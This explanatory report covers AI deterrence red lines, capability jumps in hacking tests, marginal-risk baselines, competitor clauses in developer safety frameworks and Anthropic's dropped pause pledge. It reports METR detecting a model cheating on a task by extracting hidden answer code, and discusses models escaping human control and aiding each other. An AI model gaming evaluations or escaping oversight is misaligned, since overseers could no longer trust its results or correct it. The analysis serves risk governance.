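| Step | Who can see it | Can anyone undo it? | Why it alarms nobody alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat larger training run | The developer, and rivals with good spies | The developer can shelve the model but keeps what it learned | Each new model tends to need a bigger run than the last |
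| More installed computing power | Anyone who tracks chip sales and construction | Yes, but only by idling or wrecking expensive equipment | The same chips run ordinary services |
| A version update to a hosted model | Every user, though not what changed inside | Yes, the developer can restore the old version | The developer presents it as routine maintenance |
| Further training or added tools | Whoever does the work | Partly, since the technique may already have spread | People have already accepted the underlying model |
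| An open-weight release | Everyone | No | Similar models are usually available already |
| More of the research done by AI | The developer's staff | Partly, since the discoveries remain | It looks like better office software |

A developer can reverse most of these steps more easily than a rival can force it to. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, a developer might well notice sabotage during training because it tracks the model's performance closely. It could then restart from the last good copy, so the sabotage would delay the developer but not stop it.

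Outsiders can most easily see steps that add chips, computing power or datacenters, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that these are unreliable guides to progress. A government that stockpiles chips may be planning a national cloud service. Better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

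Further training and added tools are even harder to track. A developer can train a finished model further on programming, or connect it to software that lets it run commands and check its own work. MIRI notes that this can increase a model's abilities considerably, in ways that even its developer can't fully foresee. A regulator that tested a model in January could therefore be badly wrong about its abilities by June, even though nobody had trained a new model from scratch.

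### Why a rival may never find its trigger

MAIM relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, so each state has to decide which step would make it act. MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. Nobody should be able to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. Two concern the threat, which the deterrer must plausibly have the means and the will to carry out. Finally, the threatened harm must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits.

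MIRI thinks the red line is the weakest part of MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, one of MAIM's proposers, has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But AI already speeds up researchers, and MIRI expects the speedup to grow smoothly. A developer could go from AI that writes some of the code to AI that runs most of the experiments without a rival being able to say on any given day that it had crossed the line. MIRI also thinks a line at full automation would be dangerously late, since progress after that point might be too fast for anyone to identify and stop.

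Moving the line back to an earlier capability creates other problems. Developers improve models broadly, so a model trained to be excellent at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers also can't predict how well the next model will do a particular task, such as finding software flaws. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals into allowing inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

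Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) reviews the arguments for and against MAIM. It describes how the United States might slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs, so that China never sees a clear break that would prompt it to intervene. Nuclear deterrence avoids this difficulty because a nuclear strike is unmistakable, and Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equivalent. Hendrycks replied under their article that automating research would probably take months, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it, and that states could refine their red lines by talking to each other.

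As the continuity argument holds, no point on a smooth curve is naturally special, but people often draw lines on such curves anyway. California simply picked 10²⁶ operations. It is harder to get a state to risk a war over a project slightly past an arbitrary point when that state tolerated one slightly short of it. Delaney doesn't think this settles the matter, partly because a vague threat can still deter. He estimates about a 60 percent chance that China would seriously delay American AI development by sabotage if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless.

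Delaney and Hendrycks agree that a state should fear the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than the rival's absolute level. This affects what counts as a small step. If both countries improve at the same pace, neither gains much on the other, even though both may have passed a point that would have horrified them a few years earlier. If one stands still, a series of modest steps by the other can become a frightening lead.

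### What AI researchers think of red lines

AI researchers are divided on whether red lines would work, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The paper draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025, with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

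Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. One was that a precise line tends to miss the danger it stands for. A developer can check whether a model passes a given test, but people fear "autonomous self-improvement", which is very hard to measure. One forecaster said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Another problem was enforcement. A researcher at a leading company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance.

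They also worried about drawing a line too early, which would block useful work, or too late, when it would be useless. Anyone trying to deter salami tactics has the same problem, because they know least when acting would help most. One company researcher argued that developers might reach any threshold set now and find that it was "not that big of a deal", so that the rule would look silly in hindsight. That may well be true of a particular threshold, but developers could make the same argument at every later one, and a regulator that accepted it each time would have no limit left.

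Almost all the interviewees favored making developers disclose more, and five clearly preferred that to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. Their proposals included mandatory reports on how much AI research a developer has automated. Disclosure would matter most if companies stopped releasing their best research models. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected companies to release them. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, in which 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research models for internal use.

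They also disagreed about whether progress would be smooth. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. If the academics are right, a deterrer might see a clear break after all, but with little warning.

These interviews are better evidence of why people hold each view than of how common it is. Only about one in seven of the people invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks and recommendations. One researcher devised the categories alone, and an AI model did part of the sorting.

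### How big the steps have been

The continuity argument assumes that each step really is small. In hacking, where testers published several before-and-after results in 2026, many steps were large.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security firm Irregular, reports on shorter tasks the firm gave to two of the same OpenAI models. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports how two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did on AISI's earlier simulations, a 32-step attack on a company network and an attack on an industrial control system. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives results from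 the Chinese developer Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Change of model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy (AISI) | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
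| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Older to newer Claude Mythos Preview | 32-step network attack (AISI) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Older to newer Claude Mythos Preview | Industrial control system (AISI) | No earlier model succeeded | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | Exploiting real software flaws (Moonshot) | 33.3% | 81% |

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks large on one test and very small on another, partly because small differences compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 stages and one failure ends it. A model that gets through each stage 90 percent of the time completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time. At 97 percent per stage it succeeds 38 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 72 percent of the time. Real models can retry, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but they show how a gradual gain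 in skill can suddenly increase what an attacker can do.

The tests also can't measure differences beyond either end of their scales. A model that nearly solved Zero Energy and one that never came close would both score zero, and Irregular's tasks can't show any improvement beyond 100 percent. A deterrer that watches only short tasks might miss a dangerous change, while one that watches a single hard simulation might notice a gradual change only after months.

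Some of the samples are small enough that a lead could be due to luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the 32-step attack, the newer one would still get at least that big a lead nearly one time in five. The Zero Energy result is much more lopsided, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. However, AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Customers using the models with safeguards on would not get the same results.

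Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. The name Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests a minor revision of K3, and Moonshot built it by training K3 further, but it scored more than twice as high. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the gain by less than a fifth. A version trained with that material scored 90.5 percent.

Sometimes even a tester with special access can't measure a step. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's unedited reasoning. The estimate still depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR had never detected so much cheating by a public model in that test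 setup. A foreign intelligence agency with much less access would probably do worse.

### Jumps and creep

A deterrer can treat a large jump as an open challenge because it can point to a particular model, developer, date and result that anyone can repeat. It doesn't have to explain why this step was worse than the last dozen. On the day AISI published its findings, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre posted *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). An agency probably wouldn't write that about a model that had improved by 2 points. When progress is gradual, each developer can truthfully say that its model is barely different from the one before, so the deterrer has to object to the whole series or keep quiet.

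However, calling an advance a jump doesn't commit anyone to penalizing it. Constantin reports that the British agency told organizations to reassess their own resilience, which is advice to potential victims and requires nothing of the developer.

Even after a jump in capability, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a limit. OpenAI's rules rate a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High", if it can, for example, develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but could not rule out Critical for the upcoming Astra. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but didn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI later judged that its own results supported the Critical rating. A developer can act before such a disagreement is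 settled by treating a model as over the limit when it can't rule that out.

The 2026 results therefore weaken the claim that AI progress gives a deterrer nothing to respond to, at least in hacking. They are less useful for the most worrying threshold, the automation of AI research, because much of that change happens inside companies, where no outside tester runs before-and-after comparisons.

### Open weights as a fait accompli

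An open-weight release is the closest thing in AI to a fait accompli, and it is harder to reverse than a land grab. Ukraine could in principle retake Crimea, but neither a government nor the developer can retrieve every copy of the weights from private computers around the world.

Users can strip out a model's safeguards and also add dangerous abilities that it lacked (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The developer may never find out, so any precaution has to come before release. For this reason, Moonshot removed the hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) places the decision amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking. The company planned to publish the model's weights by November 4, 2026. Once they are public, anyone with enough hacking material and computing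 power can try to train the missing ability back in.

Releases like this still tend to pass without much alarm because comparable models already exist. According to Moonshot, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test, so K3.1 Pro, at 81 percent, added little to what people could already download. But it was a huge advance over Moonshot's own previous model. Both comparisons are accurate, and a developer will naturally prefer the one that makes its step look smaller.

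OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that the model came within 1.2 percentage points of one of OpenAI's best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI published the weights, although its researchers had concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

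Nobody can undo a release, so a deterrer has to stop it beforehand or rely on punishment to discourage the next one. British and American government bodies have recognized that restricting the release of the most capable open models would be among the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. Such a decision would need more confidence than current tests can give. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but a model that passes may still be dangerous in ways the testers didn't think to try. A government would have to block a popular release on that evidence, while very similar models were already available to download.

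## How can many developers pass a limit together when each stays within it?

Many developers can pass a limit together if each one compares its new model only with the models that already exist. Each release then looks like a small addition, but it also raises the baseline for the next developer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was a small addition by this measure, though a large advance on the company's previous model.

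Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate. Catastrophes are too rare to give good statistics on the total, but testers can measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, call assessing marginal risk generally sensible, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

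### One model, four baselines

Suppose a new model would let untrained people succeed at some attack in 5 percent of their attempts. How dangerous the model seems depends heavily on what it is compared with.

| Compared with | Success rate there | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 1% | 4 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 2% | 3 points |
| The firm's own last model | 4% | 1 point |
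| The best model anyone offers | 4.8% | 0.2 points |

The danger is the same in every row, but the figure in the bottom row falls to zero if a rival releases something slightly better first.

The top row takes the most work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into steps and estimates each one for a world without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert reviewers. It then estimates how much language models change the result. A world without AI has no danger comparable to an AI escaping human control, so for that danger, comparing against this baseline counts the whole risk.

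Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the safety policies they reviewed, developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline and to be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it reaches that level. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge new systems against a stable baseline, whereas AI developers use several, including human performance.

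*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Percentages are also misleading over a series of releases, since each 5 percent increase is larger than the last.

### Fifteen releases that all obey the rule

A rule might forbid any release that adds more than 5 percent to the risk of the riskiest model already available. If that risk starts at 100, the first firm can release a model at 105, the second at 110.25, and the third at about 115.8. If fifteen firms each release one model in turn and use their full allowance, the last model's risk is 100 × 1.05¹⁵, or about 208. The risk has more than doubled, although every firm obeyed the rule.

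A fixed limit of 50 percent above the start would have intervened much earlier. The eighth release reaches about 148, which is just under the limit. The ninth would reach 155, so that firm would have to hold its model back or make it safer. Other rules give other results:

| What each release may do | Riskiest model after fifteen firms release one each |
|---|---|
| Add 5% to the riskiest model available | 208 |
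| Add 5 points to the riskiest model available | 175 |
| Add 5% to the firm's own last model | 105 |
| Add 5% to the riskiest model available, up to a fixed limit | No more than 150 |

The third row assumes that every firm starts at 100. If firms measured only against their own last models, each would need fifteen releases to reach 208, for a total of 225 releases across all firms. If they measure against competitors, they reach 208 after fifteen releases in total, because each firm's allowance starts where another firm's ended. A single firm can do something similar by splitting a 30 percent increase into six small releases.

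Real releases don't follow this pattern exactly. Many add nothing to the top of the range, and fifteen firms that released on the same day would all measure from 100 and stop at 105. Better defenses against hacking or disease could also offset some of the added danger. But several hacking results from 2026 were far larger steps than 5 percent, and nobody can measure risk precisely enough to enforce a 5 percent rule.

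A baseline that moves with the state of the art can only get safer if no increase in danger is allowed. European transport regulation has such a rule, called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI developers would find this rule hard to copy because a test with a margin of error can't distinguish a zero increase from a small one. A ban on "meaningful" increases therefore permits any increase too small for the tests to detect.

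### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Training it to stop refusing harmful requests brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it on biology with a web browser and, separately, on hacking contests. They assumed an attacker with technical experts and millions of dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

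The retrained gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with open-weight models on four biology tests, it was clearly ahead on one, slightly ahead of a DeepSeek model on another, and about level with at least one rival on the other two. Without the extra training and the browser, gpt-oss was equal or nearly equal to another open-weight model on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

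The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the extra training only to their own model. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could get out of the rival models, so the study probably errs on the cautious side by overstating what gpt-oss added.

The baseline also changed during the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, found in separate tests that the retrained gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. Two of the three open-weight models in OpenAI's main comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished those tests.

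OpenAI was probably right that gpt-oss added little, but gpt-oss then became one of the models already available. A developer whose next open model beat it by another 3 to 5 points could run the same study and honestly reach the same conclusion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published about five months before gpt-oss, calls it "a slippery slope" to base open-weight release decisions on comparisons with a developer's previous release.

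Some open-weight developers now accept part of this criticism. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think that an open model adds minimal risk if it only matches what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But they also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, which warns that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. They recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

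Their own scheme has a moving baseline, though, because it prescribes the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the closed-model frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. As the frontier rises, an open model with a given ability to help an attacker would need less and less checking.

### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues looked for this reasoning in companies' safety frameworks. Thirteen organizations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of them compared risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

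OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, applies if another developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts and judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, share information to support its claim, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

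Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version was much more permissive. If another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

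Including rivals who were only about to pass a threshold made the clause much riskier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies that count the models they expect from competitors may each behave recklessly because they expect the others to. If two firms each believed the other was about to release a model without safeguards, both could drop their own, though neither had planned to.

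The other four companies left more to interpretation. Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind can relax security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

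Under Meta's test, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies the test in practice.

### What a company would have to get right

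A company that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor's has to be right that the competitor's model is as capable as it seems, that the competitor's safeguards are as weak as they seem, and that copying them will leave the total risk about the same.

Companies struggle to judge capability even in their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have little more than published test results, which may overstate the model's abilities and may not be comparable with its own results. Safeguards are even harder to judge, since a developer may keep some of them secret, and two developers can get similar protection by different methods. A company under commercial pressure is likely to overestimate its rival's capabilities and underestimate its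 rival's safeguards, because both errors save it time and money.

Even if the company judges its rival correctly, the total risk may rise. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack and an equally capable model without safeguards is available. If all of them know about it and can easily switch, the careful company's safeguards stop nobody. If 200 of them know only the careful company's more famous model, or can't run an open-weight one, those safeguards may stop up to 200 people.

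Williams and colleagues question whether attackers know about the riskier model and whether they can easily switch to it. They also think a second unguarded model would probably be of some extra use to an attacker who already had one. The two models may have different strengths, and the attacker could use each for the part it does best.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If one popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second one that does the same will harm its own users as well. The risk of losing control may add up too. If each of fifteen models had an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escaping would be about 14 percent. The figure would be lower if the models shared flaws and so tended to fail together, but it could be higher if escaped models helped each other.

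### A sudden fall or a slow rise

The competitor clauses could raise the total risk in two ways. One is a race to the bottom, in which one developer drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid a commercial disadvantage. The least responsible developer then in effect sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the developer it is responding to would slow this decline, but a company can keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than a developer with very weak safeguards.

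The slow route, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog in gradually heated water, doesn't require any developer to be irresponsible. Several companies each make a defensible decision that adds a little risk, as with the fifteen releases, and nobody is responsible for adding up the risks. A regulator would know whom to confront in a race to the bottom, but here it would have to tell the ninth firm that it can't do what the previous eight did.

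Some courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, but in some jurisdictions courts would hold all five owners liable anyway. It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI developers this way, but a company that introduced a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

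### Why a careful firm might want the clause

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. Safeguards take money and time, and some of them protect nobody unless other developers have them too. Security against theft is the best example. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a company does little for the public by guarding its own weights against spies. Google DeepMind's clause mostly concerns this case. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice also seems to let companies compare themselves with open models when they decide on security, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

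A fixed baseline can also penalize a careful developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members at the time were the same six companies, warns that a standard set in 2023 and never adjusted could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards. Without industry-wide or international standards, the developer might not be able to keep to it. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI. But the Forum also sees a danger in letting the baseline move, which it calls "risk creep", and adds that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody.

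If the careful firm falls behind or leaves the market, the remaining developers may be the careless ones. That would be a real loss, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep up. It is most persuasive when the rival model is already public and the safeguard is expensive, and much less persuasive when the rival model is only a forecast.

A calculation of marginal risk also tends to leave out how other developers react. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that one company's safeguards can lead others to improve theirs. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence because he is describing his own company's success. But if he is even partly right,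 a safeguard that stops no attackers today may still be worth keeping, and removing it would do more damage than the direct effect suggests. Suppose a company adds 1 unit of risk by dropping a safeguard, and each of four competitors then has a 50% chance of doing the same. The expected increase is 3 units, but the company would record only 1.

### The clauses now

OpenAI's clause may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

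The clause would be easiest to invoke in response to open-weight models, because anyone can test what they can do and it is well known that users can remove their safeguards. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so within a year or so of adding a safeguard, OpenAI could argue that an open model had made it much less useful. OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the total risk. That is harder, because far more people can use a hosted model than can run a very large open one.

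Anthropic has removed the clause that made an exception for a dangerous competitor, but the reasoning behind it now has a larger role, because the current policy takes competitors into account from the start. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, explains that the company used to promise acceptable absolute risk from its own models whatever other developers did. It now separates the safeguards it expects to maintain regardless of competitors from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry and can't promise to follow alone.

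Anthropic has also made this reasoning more visible. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

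The policy describes two situations in which Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) until it can make a strong case for safety. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic must then match. Neither covers the situation in the old clause, where a competitor is just as advanced and has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

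The policy still measures one threshold against a fixed baseline, described in a footnote. The threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a competitor's latest release doesn't make an Anthropic model look any safer on this measure.

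## Have the limits on AI developers moved, and what has drawn a response?

Since 2023, AI developers have dropped some of the limits they set for themselves, interpreted others narrowly when they wanted to release a model, and made a few stricter. The clearest responses in 2026, from governments and the companies, followed incidents in which AI systems gained access they weren't supposed to have.

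### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar frameworks by May 2024. Each level of dangerous capability required a matching set of safeguards, which Anthropic called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify, as it explains in its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

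The policy affected what Anthropic did. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest model would be little help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that the company would have become as good at blocking requests for help with such weapons without the policy. The classifiers needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that help was easier to get for a goal the company had announced in public. Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this one.

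ASL-4 was much harder to meet. Staff generally took it to require protecting model weights from hackers backed by a foreign government, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. The research organization RAND had called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to meet the standard in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

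Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a report in TIME.

Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he says it was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The old policy assumed that a model would at some point clearly cross a line. Anthropic instead found a wide gray zone in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Nine months after turning on ASL-3, and despite a large randomized trial, it still couldn't say whether the risk from its models' help with biological weapons was low or high. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had hoped to use a clear crossing to persuade governments and rivals to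 act. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in the gray zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

Karnofsky also thinks the policy put pressure on Anthropic's judgment, because declaring that a model had reached the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, at great commercial cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked those capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Self-imposed limits generally have this weakness. A heavy penalty is meant to discourage a company from crossing a line, but when the company itself decides whether it has crossed, the penalty also discourages it from admitting that it has.

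Others at Anthropic put more weight on competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it also publishes a report on the risks from its models, including those that only its own staff use, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. Outsiders learn more from these reports than from the old policy, but a finding of high risk doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

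*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions relying on it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. He says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

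The critics are right that a promise is worth much less if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. But the promise did influence Anthropic while it was easier to keep, as the ASL-3 safeguards show. It was weakest for the most dangerous models, where it mattered most.

Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, making nine in under three years, according to the policy's change log. For most of the recent versions, it publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous text, so outsiders can at least see each change. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, it no longer had a general commitment to pause.

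### Separate rules for the law

New laws have made safety frameworks partly enforceable, but Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by writing separate frameworks for legal compliance. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53 just before the law took effect. The document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as an account of how its practices fit California's law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). Its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond what the law requires.

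A company might reasonably do this so that it can try ambitious rules without risking a fine whenever it falls short. But this also lets it weaken its more demanding promises without changing the document that regulators enforce.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety*. By the time it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the framework covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). The number of versions is a poor guide to whether a company's limits are getting looser, because one document can cover more dangers and also contain more exceptions,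 such as Google DeepMind's clause on public models with weaker security.

### Three disputed releases

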